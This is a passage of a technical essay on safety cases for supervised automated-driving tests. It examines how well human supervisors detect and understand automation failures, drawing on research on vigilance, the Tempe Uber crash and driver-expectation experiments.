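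Engineers who work on redundant systems write the correction as a covariance:

P(both fail) = average P(automation fails) × average P(supervisor misses) + covariance

The covariance is calculated by multiplying each scene's two differences from the average, one for the automation's failure probability and one for the supervisor's miss probability, and averaging the products over all scenes. In the hard scene, the automation's failure probability is 0.0009 above average and the supervisor's miss probability is 0.019 above. In the easy scene, both are below average by the same amounts. The product is 0.0000171 in both scenes, so the covariance is also 0.0000171. Adding it to 0.00002, the product of the two averages, gives the true probability that both fail, 0.0000371.

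The idea comes from software, where engineers hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used a model to show that independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are difficult for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods. They showed that this diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely, and that in theory the versions could fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. Their model includes a covariance term, which measures how far the same inputs are difficult for both versions. Strigini and colleagues applied this term to a person and a machine reading the same X-ray,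 though they were unsure how feasible it would be to estimate.

The covariance is negative when the supervisor tends to do well where the automation does badly. For example, T might often fail to interpret a police officer's hand signals, which most people understand at once. Swapping the two miss probabilities in the table would leave the averages unchanged but reduce the joint probability to 0.29 in 100,000. The same pair of averages can therefore give joint probabilities that differ by a factor of almost 13.

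A crowded scene can be hard for both the automation and its supervisor, as in an accident that Banerjee and colleagues describe. A Waymo prototype in Mountain View, California, was approaching an intersection when a pedestrian began to cross. The automation decided to yield but did not stop, so the test driver took over as a precaution. A car in front was also yielding, and a vehicle behind in the next lane was changing lanes. The driver could do little but brake, and the vehicle behind hit the rear of the test car.

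The correlation affects which faults are worth fixing. In a numerical example with realistic but invented figures, Strigini and colleagues made the X-ray aid ten times less likely to miss a cancer on easy films, which were 90% of the total. The chance that the reader missed a cancer fell only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult films, the other 10%, lowered it to 17.1%. The imbalance is greater for Vehicle T. Eliminating every automation failure in the easy scene would cut T's failure rate by 5% but would reduce unmitigated failures only from 3.71 to 3.705 in 100,000.

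### A backup that never gets bored

Improving the automation can make its backup less effective, even when the backup stays fully attentive. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, demonstrated this with a simulated car in which a simple program, called a safety monitor, replaced the human supervisor. A neural network drove the car using camera images, while the safety monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and braked if a collision was coming.

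They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. Each run continued without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the runs that crashed, letting the monitor brake in the last two seconds, and counted how many crashes it prevented.

The largest reversal came in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
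|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it, because the share of would-be crashes that the monitor missed had grown from 25% to 40%. An engineer who measured the monitor on the second version and assumed that it would do equally well on the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

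The monitor ran the same code throughout, so the difference must come from the crashes. The better network had fewer crashes overall but more of the kind that the monitor could not stop. If every kind of failure had become rarer and the monitor had remained equally good at stopping each kind, the total would have fallen. With a human supervisor, the total can rise even when every kind of failure becomes rarer, because the supervisor's attention can decline. A company therefore has to check each release for new or more frequent kinds of failure, and separately check for changes in its supervisors.

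Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that such reversals can happen, so a safety argument cannot assume that they are impossible or rare. They do not suggest that real cars will behave like their simulated one, which crashed every kilometre or two without the monitor. Extra training also did not always make matters worse. With the monitor, the fifth version was safer than the first in all four traffic conditions.

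### Looking for the valley on real roads

The little field data published so far can neither confirm the valley nor rule it out. A proper test would follow supervisors while the automation's failure rate changed and count the failures they missed as well as those they caught. Most published records include only interventions.

This makes disengagement figures misleading. Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. It includes unnecessary interventions by nervous drivers and leaves out dangerous situations that nobody noticed and that ended harmlessly by luck. If supervisors who had been catching nearly every failure began to miss half of them, disengagements would fall by almost half, and the company would appear to be making excellent progress even though the automation had not changed.

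Waymo's California figures are weak evidence of the valley. Between the two annual reports that Banerjee and colleagues compiled, its distance per disengagement rose from about 1,200 miles to 5,200, while its distance per accident fell from about 47,000 miles to 40,000. But Waymo had 16 accidents in the second period, compared with the 13 or 14 expected at the earlier rate, and chance easily explains the difference. The count also includes collisions that no supervisor could reasonably have prevented. In one, a Waymo car stopped before a right turn and then edged forward to see the traffic, and the driver behind misread the movement and ran into it.

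Reaction times in the California reports are short, averaging 0.83 to 0.87 seconds in the studies that *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reviews. Those studies predict, but have not measured, an increase as test drivers come to trust the automation. California measures reaction time from when the driver is alerted to the failure, so the average does not cover failures without an alert, which vehicle T's supervisor has to notice unaided.

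Another set of results points weakly the other way. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises a survey of reports up to 2019, which found that disengagements initiated by the automation became rarer with experience, but the rate of those initiated by the driver stayed high. The survey attributes this to a continuing lack of trust. Test drivers were evidently still intervening, but the rate doesn't show whether they did so at the right moments, since a driver who sometimes takes over needlessly can still miss a real failure.

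Newer work on production cars has the same gap. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems. Each clip begins ten seconds before the assistance switches off, so a failure that the driver never responded to may leave no clip. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off, and in 78.5% of these the danger of a collision was more acute in the next five seconds than in the previous five. Counting every takeover as a mitigated failure would therefore make the miss probability look too low.

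*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The car's consistent behaviour made users feel more at ease, and some noticed changes in their own attention. One reported driving "maybe a mile" of a 600-mile trip by hand. These accounts fit the first half of Koopman's argument, that supervisors relax as failures become rare. They cannot show whether the probability that a supervisor misses a failure grows fast enough to outweigh the improvement in automation.

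*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) comes closer to providing the right kind of data. It covers 6.1 million miles and reports every actual contact with another road user or object, as well as the contacts that, according to simulation, would have happened if the trained operator had not taken over. An analyst could estimate a miss probability by counting the actual contacts that an operator should have prevented, then dividing that number by the sum of those contacts and the simulated ones. Repeating this for each software release would show whether the miss probability rises as failures become rarer, and how fast. These estimates would depend on how well the simulation predicts what other road users would have done.

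### Arguing the failure profile at every release

The product model quantifies part of G6, the failure-profile goal in the tree for vehicle T. Suppose the company accepts one unmitigated failure per million miles. T's old software failed once every 1,000 miles, so its supervisors could miss no more than 1 failure in 1,000. The new release fails once every 10,000 miles, so its supervisors may miss 1 in 100. This easier target makes relaxing supervision seem reasonable, but supervisors who met the old target will fail the new one if they now miss 1 failure in 50.

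G6 also needs a sub-goal that the tree did not have:

- G6.4 (goal): No kind of failure that supervisors handle poorly has become more common since the last release.
  - Sn12 (solution): Comparison of failures by type of scene, for the old and new releases.

If G6.4 is false, the release might still be acceptable, but the company would have to show that the total risk had not risen. Without G6.4, a release like the fifth version of the simulated network could pass just because its failure rate was lower.

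A long record of improvement cannot replace this comparison. Zhao and colleagues point out that a downward trend in failures does not mean that every update is an improvement. A forecast from the trend is least trustworthy just after an update, when the company needs it, because it cannot reflect a sudden deterioration until failures start to occur.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must reassess the whole combination of automation and backup each time the automation changes, and they acknowledge that this is far more work than assessing each part once. For small changes, a method based on the model by Strigini and colleagues would take less work. The company records how likely supervisors are to miss a failure in each kind of scene, then recalculates the total with the new release's failure rates. This works as long as supervisors still behave as they did when the company measured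 them. That is a poor assumption after a release that makes failures ten times rarer, so the company has to stage failures again, in the proportions in which the new software produces them. Showing that supervisors miss no more than 1 in 100 would take a great many trials.

The timing of those trials also matters. In the first week after an update, supervisors still expect the software to fail and keep the habits they learned on the worse version. Results from that week could make G4 and G6 look well supported, but they could be out of date by the third uneventful month, even if the software has not changed.

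## The claim that the supervisor detects the failure

Detection means that the supervisor notices that the automation is failing or about to fail. Seeing the hazard is not enough. A supervisor in vehicle T who sees a pedestrian step off the kerb detects the failure only on realising that T is not braking for that pedestrian. Detection is complete at that moment, before the supervisor has decided what to do.

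The tree for vehicle T supports this claim, G4.2, with only one item of evidence, the detection rates in staged failures. If those rates are poor, the company also needs to know why. Three sub-goals separate the possible reasons:

- G4.2.1: The supervisor is fit and attentive throughout the run.
- G4.2.2: Every failure in C3, the list of failures that would cause harm with nobody in the seat, produces a cue that a person in the driver's seat can perceive.
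- G4.2.3: The supervisor notices the cue and takes it as a sign of failure.

All three sub-goals have to hold for the same failure, so modest weaknesses in each combine into a large one. Suppose the supervisor is attentive at the start of 95% of failures, 98% of failures produce a cue, and an attentive supervisor notices 97% of cues. The supervisor then misses about 1 failure in 10. T's latest release could tolerate 1 in 100, and that allowance also has to cover late and wrong responses. Even if detection used up the whole allowance, each sub-goal could go unmet in only about 1 of every 300 failures.

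### Announced and silent failures

Some failures trigger an alert. In 2018, Uber's test cars sounded one alert before they reached the edge of their mapped area and another if a sensor fault made the automation disengage, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). For failures like these, a company can support G4.2.2 by testing the alert. A silent failure triggers no alert, usually because the software has not identified anything wrong.

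Both an alerted failure and a silent one occurred on the drive that killed Elaine Herzberg. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the supervisor took manual control three seconds later. A company that counted this event as evidence for G4.2 would have recorded a success, but the supervisor then missed the silent failure that led to the crash.

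Silent failures also differ in what the supervisor can perceive. If T steers towards a parked van, the movement is a cue, and even a supervisor who is looking elsewhere may feel it. If T fails to brake for a pedestrian, the vehicle's motion does not change, and the only cue is that braking does not begin where it should. Only a supervisor who expects braking at that point can perceive its absence.

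On route R, T normally starts to brake 32 metres before a pedestrian. If it does not, the supervisor has 1.3 seconds to respond. But suppose T sometimes brakes later and harder, starting at 22 metres. The supervisor then cannot tell a failure from a late stop until T passes the 22-metre point, when only 0.6 seconds remain. Evidence for G4.2.2 therefore has to include how consistently T brakes when it is working properly.

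A display that outlines the pedestrians T has recognised would give the supervisor a cue before the 32-metre point, because a pedestrian T had not recognised would have no outline. But the supervisor would have to look at the display to notice this, which means looking away from the pedestrian unless the display is on the windscreen.

Supervisors can also miss events that trigger an alert. For example, a supervisor might bump the accelerator when the car hits a pothole and switch off the automation without realising it. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues) describes a second alert that can follow if the supervisor's lack of input suggests that the change of control was accidental or went unnoticed. If the supervisor still does nothing, the system can alert support staff.

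### How attention fades

People who watch for rare signals get worse at detecting them the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* traces the research to Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is more likely when signals are rare and the task is undemanding, as is the case when supervising a test car with good software.

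Recent research on automated driving uses similarly short periods. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), researchers had drivers sit through seven three-minute laps of a test track, a monotonous drive designed to cause fatigue. The car drove itself at up to 50 km/h, the same limit as on route R. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) notes that drivers vary greatly in how well they sustain attention. An average detection rate could therefore hide a few supervisors who miss far more than their colleagues, so a safety case needs results for individuals.

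There is less data on professionals. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) reports a survey of 32 test operators of driverless taxis in Wuhan, China, about the situations in which they took over and when they felt tired. A questionnaire can show when operators feel tired, but not how many failures they miss.

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants watched the road for 40 minutes while a simulated car drove itself. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they also reacted more slowly. A supervisor who began by catching 99 failures in 100 and declined that much would end up catching about 69.

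The team later tested 60 drivers in another 40-minute simulation. Rice University (2019) presented this as evidence that the vigilance decrement extends to monitoring an automated car. According to KTTZ, a Texas radio station, drivers in this research had to spot vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections and were intruding into the driver's lane, and tell them apart from vehicles that had stopped safely. Electronics360 reports that accuracy fell by 7% to 21%.

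These percentages do not transfer directly to vehicle T. KTTZ describes the participants as students, and nobody in a simulator can get hurt, which may make people less careful. But the participants knew what kind of hazard to look for, and they met enough hazards in 40 minutes for the researchers to measure a decline. T's supervisors might wait two months for a dangerous failure, and it could be a kind they have never seen.

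Researchers also disagree about what causes the decrement. *Underload on the Road* associates it with tasks that demand too little. Greenlee told KTTZ that the high attentional demands of the task were responsible, and participants in the 2018 experiment found the monitoring stressful. Giving supervisors an extra task should help if the problem is too little demand, but it could make matters worse if the monitoring itself wears them out.

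In 2012 and 2013, Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, let employees from outside the development team use an early system on freeways after two hours of training. Although they knew the company was monitoring them, every one of them was clearly inattentive at some point, and some fell asleep for extended periods, according to Favaro and colleagues. Drivers behaved incautiously in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of sessions under 15 minutes.

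Part of that difference would appear even if attention never declined, because a longer session leaves more time for a lapse. But if lapses occurred at a constant rate, long sessions would have to last about nine times as long as short ones to explain the whole difference. If short sessions averaged 10 minutes, long ones would have to average more than an hour and a half.

The vigilance decrement sets in during a single drive. Automation complacency can build up over weeks or months, as people monitor a system less closely because it has seldom failed. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency also makes Koopman's valley of degraded supervision plausible. A company that measures attention only within a shift could miss complacency, since a supervisor might start every shift slightly less attentive than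 the one before.

Failures can become harder to detect even if the supervisor's attention never changes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, note that engineers correct the failures that test drivers report. Supervisors report the failures they notice most easily, so those that remain tend to be harder to detect. Suppose 90% of T's failures are obvious, and supervisors catch 99% of the obvious failures and 80% of the subtle ones. They miss about 3% overall. If engineers then eliminate nine-tenths of the obvious failures and none of the subtle ones, supervisors miss 11% of those that remain.

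### Evidence that a supervisor is attentive

**Selection and training.** AVSC's *Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight Procedures* (2019), from an industry consortium, recommends checks on driving records and mindset, then training in stages. The training includes fault injection on a closed course, where instructors introduce faults that the supervisor has to deal with. Of these measures, fault injection comes closest to testing detection. But a trainee on a closed course expects something to go wrong, so a good result shows that the trainee can detect a failure, but not whether they will do so during routine driving months later.

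Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving and required a break after at most 4.5 hours. A company needs such limits to argue that its supervisors are fit, because they protect against exhaustion, but they do little about a decline in vigilance that happens mostly in the first 15 minutes. After the crash, Uber limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift with a break after 2, which is still several times the length of the simulator drives.

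Waymo's published framework combines twenty countermeasures against fatigue. Supervisors rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale before they begin or resume monitoring, and a score of 6 or more signals that they should consider a break. Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use these scores to judge performance, because that would give people a reason to overstate their alertness.

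During the drive, a camera system tracks the supervisor's eyes and head. If it detects possible fatigue, it alerts the supervisor and sends video to several human raters, who judge it independently. Raters also check on supervisors routinely, and they cannot tell which clips the system flagged. This guards against a rater seeing fatigue only because the system flagged the clip.

The raters' scale includes eyelid closures of 2 seconds or longer as a sign that someone is very drowsy. T travels 28 metres in 2 seconds at 50 km/h, and a supervisor could miss the entire 1.3-second window before showing this sign. The monitoring helps a company take tired people off the road, but it cannot guarantee that a supervisor was alert when a particular failure began.

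Waymo also gives supervisors small tasks when they have had little to do for a while. For example, a voice may ask about the driving conditions, and the supervisor answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A missed task can trigger another one, and a second miss can lead to a call from support staff. The supervisor may ignore any task for safety reasons. Favaro and colleagues cite research showing that such tasks improve performance only briefly, so the system has to keep repeating them. Missed tasks are good evidence against G4.2.1, but completed ones are weaker evidence for it because answering a question is easier than noticing that a car has not started to brake.

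A second crew member in the car might see a hazard the supervisor has missed, or notice that the supervisor is looking at a phone. Waymo found that a second person is not enough to guard against fatigue. Someone in the passenger seat has a poor view of the supervisor's face and may be busy with other work. Colleagues were reluctant to report each other, and supervisors paid less attention to their own fatigue because they assumed the other person would speak up.

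If supervisors relax in the same way about watching the road, a second person could add very little to detection. Suppose a supervisor working alone misses 2% of failures, and a colleague would catch half of those. The pair then misses 1%. But if the colleague's presence makes the supervisor relax enough to miss 4%, the pair misses 2%, the same as one supervisor working alone. Waymo's observations concern fatigue, so a company would need its own trials to measure how much a second person improves detection.

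### What gaze recordings can establish

A supervisor who is looking at a phone cannot see that T has failed to brake. Gaze recordings can therefore disprove G4.1, the claim that the supervisor watches the road, and, for many silent failures, the claim that the supervisor detects the failure. They are among the most useful evidence a company can collect because they come from real shifts and cover every minute.

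Camera recordings cannot prove detection, because they show where the supervisor's eyes point and G4.2.3 concerns what the supervisor notices. Favaro and colleagues write that an assessment of engagement should include whether drivers understand the need to act, as well as whether they look at the threat. When drivers look but do not act, the problem is largely one of situational awareness, but a supervisor's gaze can also look perfect on the recordings when the supervisor has noticed nothing. Favaro and colleagues mention research on "local sleep", in which parts of the brain can be in a sleep state while the person is awake.

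Automation can also change what people notice, even when they are trying hard. Bloomfield and colleagues describe automation bias, in which people do worse with an automated aid than they would without it. A driver might overlook an obstacle because the car gave no warning, but would have seen it in an ordinary car. They cite a healthcare case study in which operators remained prone to these errors even when they were vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the system.

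To support G4.2.3, a company has to test supervisors with staged failures. The best trials would use silent failures, including missing actions, and present them without warning after a long uneventful period. For safety, these trials would have to take place in a simulator or on a closed track. The company could compare the gaze recordings of supervisors who caught the failure with those of supervisors who missed it. If both groups looked at the road equally often, good gaze data from public roads would be weak evidence of detection.

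### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a lit road in Tempe at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from vehicle data and video.

| Seconds before impact | Automation | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at the speed limit or just below it | Looks down towards her phone |
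| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never predicts that she will cross | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
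| 0.02 | Disengages when the supervisor steers | Steers left at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The automation had been failing for more than four seconds before it detected an emergency. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. The supervisor could not see any of this because her tablet showed only the route and the car's movement along it.

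However, the supervisor would have had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the moment of first detection. Four days later, a police officer driving the same car at night could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet (194 metres) before the impact site. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect Herzberg and begin to respond.

That estimate starts when the supervisor could have seen Herzberg. The failure became visible later, because a supervisor who expects the car to brake can only detect the failure once the car should be braking and isn't. If Uber's car normally braked as gently as vehicle T, at 3 m/s², it should have started braking about 65 metres away, a little over 3 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the last moment for maximum braking came about 2 seconds before impact, so the supervisor had little more than a second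 to notice the failure and brake.

The NTSB's deadline seems earlier than necessary. At the braking rate that the police determined, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, and it was that far from the point of impact roughly 1.1 seconds before the collision. The supervisor would then have had about 2 seconds after the first sign of failure to start braking. With either deadline, an attentive supervisor had a good chance of preventing Herzberg's death, although the task was harder than seeing a pedestrian and braking.

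The car also had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's automation was driving. Uber and Volvo considered these systems incompatible with Uber's, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

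The supervisor appeared well qualified. She had completed three weeks of training, which used motorised dummies to teach trainees to scan for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award. She had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. A safety case based on selection, training and shift limits would have had good evidence about her, but its claim that she would detect the failure would have been wrong.

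The video, unlike those records, showed that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation, because the show was already playing when the drive began, before her attention could have declined. Not all of Waymo's countermeasures would have helped, because Favaro and colleagues aim them mostly at involuntary lapses.

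A gaze monitor probably would have helped. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the supervisor looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. A monitor that sounded after 3 seconds would have missed the other 16, and a failure like this one could have happened during any of them. But it would have sounded during her 26.5-second glance more than 20 minutes earlier, early enough for somebody to stop the drive.

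Uber already had a camera pointed at the supervisor. Managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and kept records only when they found one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 supervisors breaking the phone policy. We can't calculate a violation rate without knowing the number of checks, but these cases show that the policy alone was not enough. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

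She was also alone in the car. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one in the driver's seat and one with a laptop to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people. Uber's second person was never a dedicated lookout, because they spent part of the time looking at a laptop. Even so, a supervisor seems unlikely to watch television for 39 minutes beside a colleague.

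The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the supervisor's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

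Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that people who study accidents tend to exaggerate what those involved should have foreseen. This is a fair caution about the seconds before impact, but a less persuasive defence of the company, which had caught 18 people using their phones and had trained its supervisors to expect jaywalkers.

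Uber had no formal safety plan and did not have the goal tree for vehicle T, but applying the tree to the crash shows which claims lacked support.

| Goal | Evidence before the crash, from the NTSB's account |
|---|---|
| G4.1: watches the road | None in use; cameras recorded every drive, but managers rarely checked |
| G4.2.1: fit and attentive | Training and work records for fitness; **none for attention** |
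| G4.2.2: every failure produces a cue | **None**; Uber relied on supervisors to recognise hazards, with no alert while braking was on hold |
| G4.2.3: notices the cue | Training with dummies on a closed course; **none for silent failures after a long quiet period** |

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's warning and emergency braking switched on. A new camera system sounded a chime when the supervisor looked away for several seconds and reported it to a manager. The camera supplied evidence for G4.1, and the Volvo warning alerted supervisors to some failures that had previously been silent. For G4.2.3, the NTSB describes more training and a driving test, but no trials that measured how often supervisors noticed a silent failure.

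## The claim that the supervisor understands the situation

Goal G5.1 in the tree for vehicle T is the claim that the supervisor has situational awareness, meaning that they know what is around T, understand what T is doing, and foresee what will happen next. It concerns mistakes such as looking straight at a pedestrian and doing nothing because they expect the car to brake.

### Endsley's three levels

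The three parts of that claim come from a model that the American engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995. At the first level, a person perceives the things that matter to the task. At the second, they understand what those things mean, and at the third, they project what will happen next. In *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2008) reviewed Endsley's articles and found that people had since applied the idea to training, design and the analysis of errors. In *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) describe situational awareness as a mental model of the driving environment that the driver has to maintain as the scene changes.

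The driver of an ordinary car mostly needs to be aware of the traffic, but a supervisor also needs to be aware of the automation. The table lists what T's supervisor would have to know when the pedestrian steps out on route R and T fails to brake.

| Level | The traffic scene | The automation |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | A pedestrian has stepped off the far kerb | T is driving itself and holding 50 km/h |
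| Understanding | The pedestrian is crossing and has not seen T | The software has not recognised the pedestrian |
| Projecting | The pedestrian will be in T's lane when T gets there | T will not brake |

The supervisor can foresee the collision only by combining the two projections. Someone who gets everything right except the last cell will wait for T to brake. Someone who knows that T won't brake, but thinks the pedestrian will stop at the centre line, will also wait.

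### When detection and understanding come apart

Suppose a fault makes T sound an alarm while a lorry is close behind. The supervisor hears it and knows that something is wrong, so detection has succeeded. But T uses the same alarm for every fault. The supervisor can pull over gently if a rear camera has failed, but has to take the wheel at once if T has stopped steering. A supervisor who guesses wrong might brake hard in front of the lorry needlessly, or keep their hands off the wheel when nobody is steering.

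In the pedestrian case, the misunderstanding comes earlier and prevents the supervisor from detecting the failure in time. The supervisor sees the pedestrian but expects T to brake, so does not recognise T's steady speed as a failure. This expectation makes both G5.1 and G4.2.3 false, since G4.2.3 is the claim that the supervisor takes the cue as a sign of failure.

A company could easily overlook either problem. If it counted only responses to alarms, it would record a success for the supervisor who misjudged the fault. If it checked only gaze recordings, it would find nothing wrong with the supervisor who watched the pedestrian and waited.

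### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) showed in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that some drivers on a test track watched a hazard and waited for the car to act. They recruited 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom developed automation or worked as test drivers. Each drove for 30 minutes behind another car, mostly at 70 km/h, in a car that kept its lane and distance very reliably. The car in front then swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane, leaving the driver about 3 seconds before impact. The object had also been briefly visible on a curve, 14 seconds before impact.

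For the first 30 drivers, the test car braked by itself. These drivers received only short instructions, and many became very inattentive. More than a third looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake or give a warning. To try to keep these drivers engaged, the researchers gave them better instructions and reminded them when they looked away for too long or, in some groups, took their hands off the wheel.

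| Instructions | Reminders | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | 30 | 7 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Total | | 76 | 21 (28%) |

The reminders changed where drivers looked. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the object, drivers with reminders spent 93% of the time looking at the road ahead, compared with 76% for drivers without them. More than a quarter still crashed, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The classroom training had even explained that the system might not detect an obstacle in the road and that the driver would then have to brake or steer.

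Victor and colleagues say the drivers saw the object but crashed because they expected the car to deal with it. In Endsley's terms, their projection was wrong. Of the 16 people who crashed after classroom training, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One remembered thinking at first, "no it might handle this". Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object.

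The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because drivers gave them after the event. A person who has just been in a crash may explain their inaction by saying they trusted the car. Some drivers may also have failed to perceive the object in time. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed it before the car in front swerved, although their eyes had been on it when it was visible on the curve.

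Looking away also mattered. Among drivers with classroom training, 38% of those who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Expectation best explains the crashes of the majority who kept their eyes on the road, but probably not every crash.

The experiment doesn't show that training is useless, either. The car braked by itself for the drivers with the least instruction, so nobody knows how many of them would have crashed without that help. The drivers also knew they were in a study, and some said that hitting the object would probably have been harmless. T's supervisors, whose job is to expect failures, may do better. But a company can't assume that its supervisors will act just because they have heard about a limit and are watching the road.

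*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports that one third of drivers crashed in a similar test, whether or not they had to keep their hands on the wheel. That work was partly from the same research programme, so it is not independent confirmation. In another of Pipkorn's experiments, the automation issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view, and no drivers crashed. Such a request makes it clear who has to act, which the supervisor has to work out alone when the automation fails silently.

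Automation can also delay a driver's response to a hazard that the driver eventually recognises. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers in a simulator began their first relevant manoeuvre later with Level 2 automation than in manual driving, and had less time left before a collision. Most had acted proactively when driving manually.

### What the supervisor has to know about the automation

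These results suggest dividing G5.1 into a claim about the traffic and four claims about the automation:

- G5.1.1: The supervisor knows which road users are near T and what they are likely to do.
- G5.1.2: The supervisor knows which mode T is in.
- G5.1.3: The supervisor knows the automation's limits and expects to act when T reaches them.
- G5.1.4: The supervisor can see T's planned path in time to judge whether it is safe.
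- G5.1.5: The supervisor's knowledge is correct for the software version now on the road.

A mode is a state of the automation that determines which tasks it performs. If T's steering assistance can switch off while its speed control stays on, T has at least three modes, and a supervisor who confuses them may leave nobody steering. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* lists mode confusion among the common problems with Level 2 cars. People can also know that the automation is on but misunderstand what they still have to do. Bloomfield and colleagues mention truck drivers who treated Level 2 features as Level 3 and let their attention lapse.

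A clear mode indicator is necessary for G5.1.2, but a test of the indicator alone shows only that the information was available. The company also has to ask supervisors at unexpected moments which mode T is in, especially just after an accidental touch of the wheel or pedals.

Supervisors' knowledge of the automation's limits is harder to secure because experience can undermine training. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that people generalise from a few interactions and may overestimate what the automation can do. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust gained during a smooth drive may override what drivers learned in training. A written exam can therefore show that a supervisor knows a limit, but not that they will remember it after two uneventful months. An exam also cannot cover limits that the engineers have not discovered.

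A company could rely less on such knowledge by giving supervisors a rule for when to act. On route R, the rule might be to brake if T passes the 32-metre point without slowing. The supervisor then does not need to know why T has failed, or whether it might still brake. The rule would cause some unnecessary interventions, and it works only if T normally brakes at a consistent distance.

Owners of production cars may not know which features their cars have. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) recommends that manufacturers give anyone who uses a car a simple way to find out. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a driver who borrows or rents a car may understand how it differs from their own and still fall back on habits from their own car. The same could happen to a test driver who moves between vehicles with different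 software.

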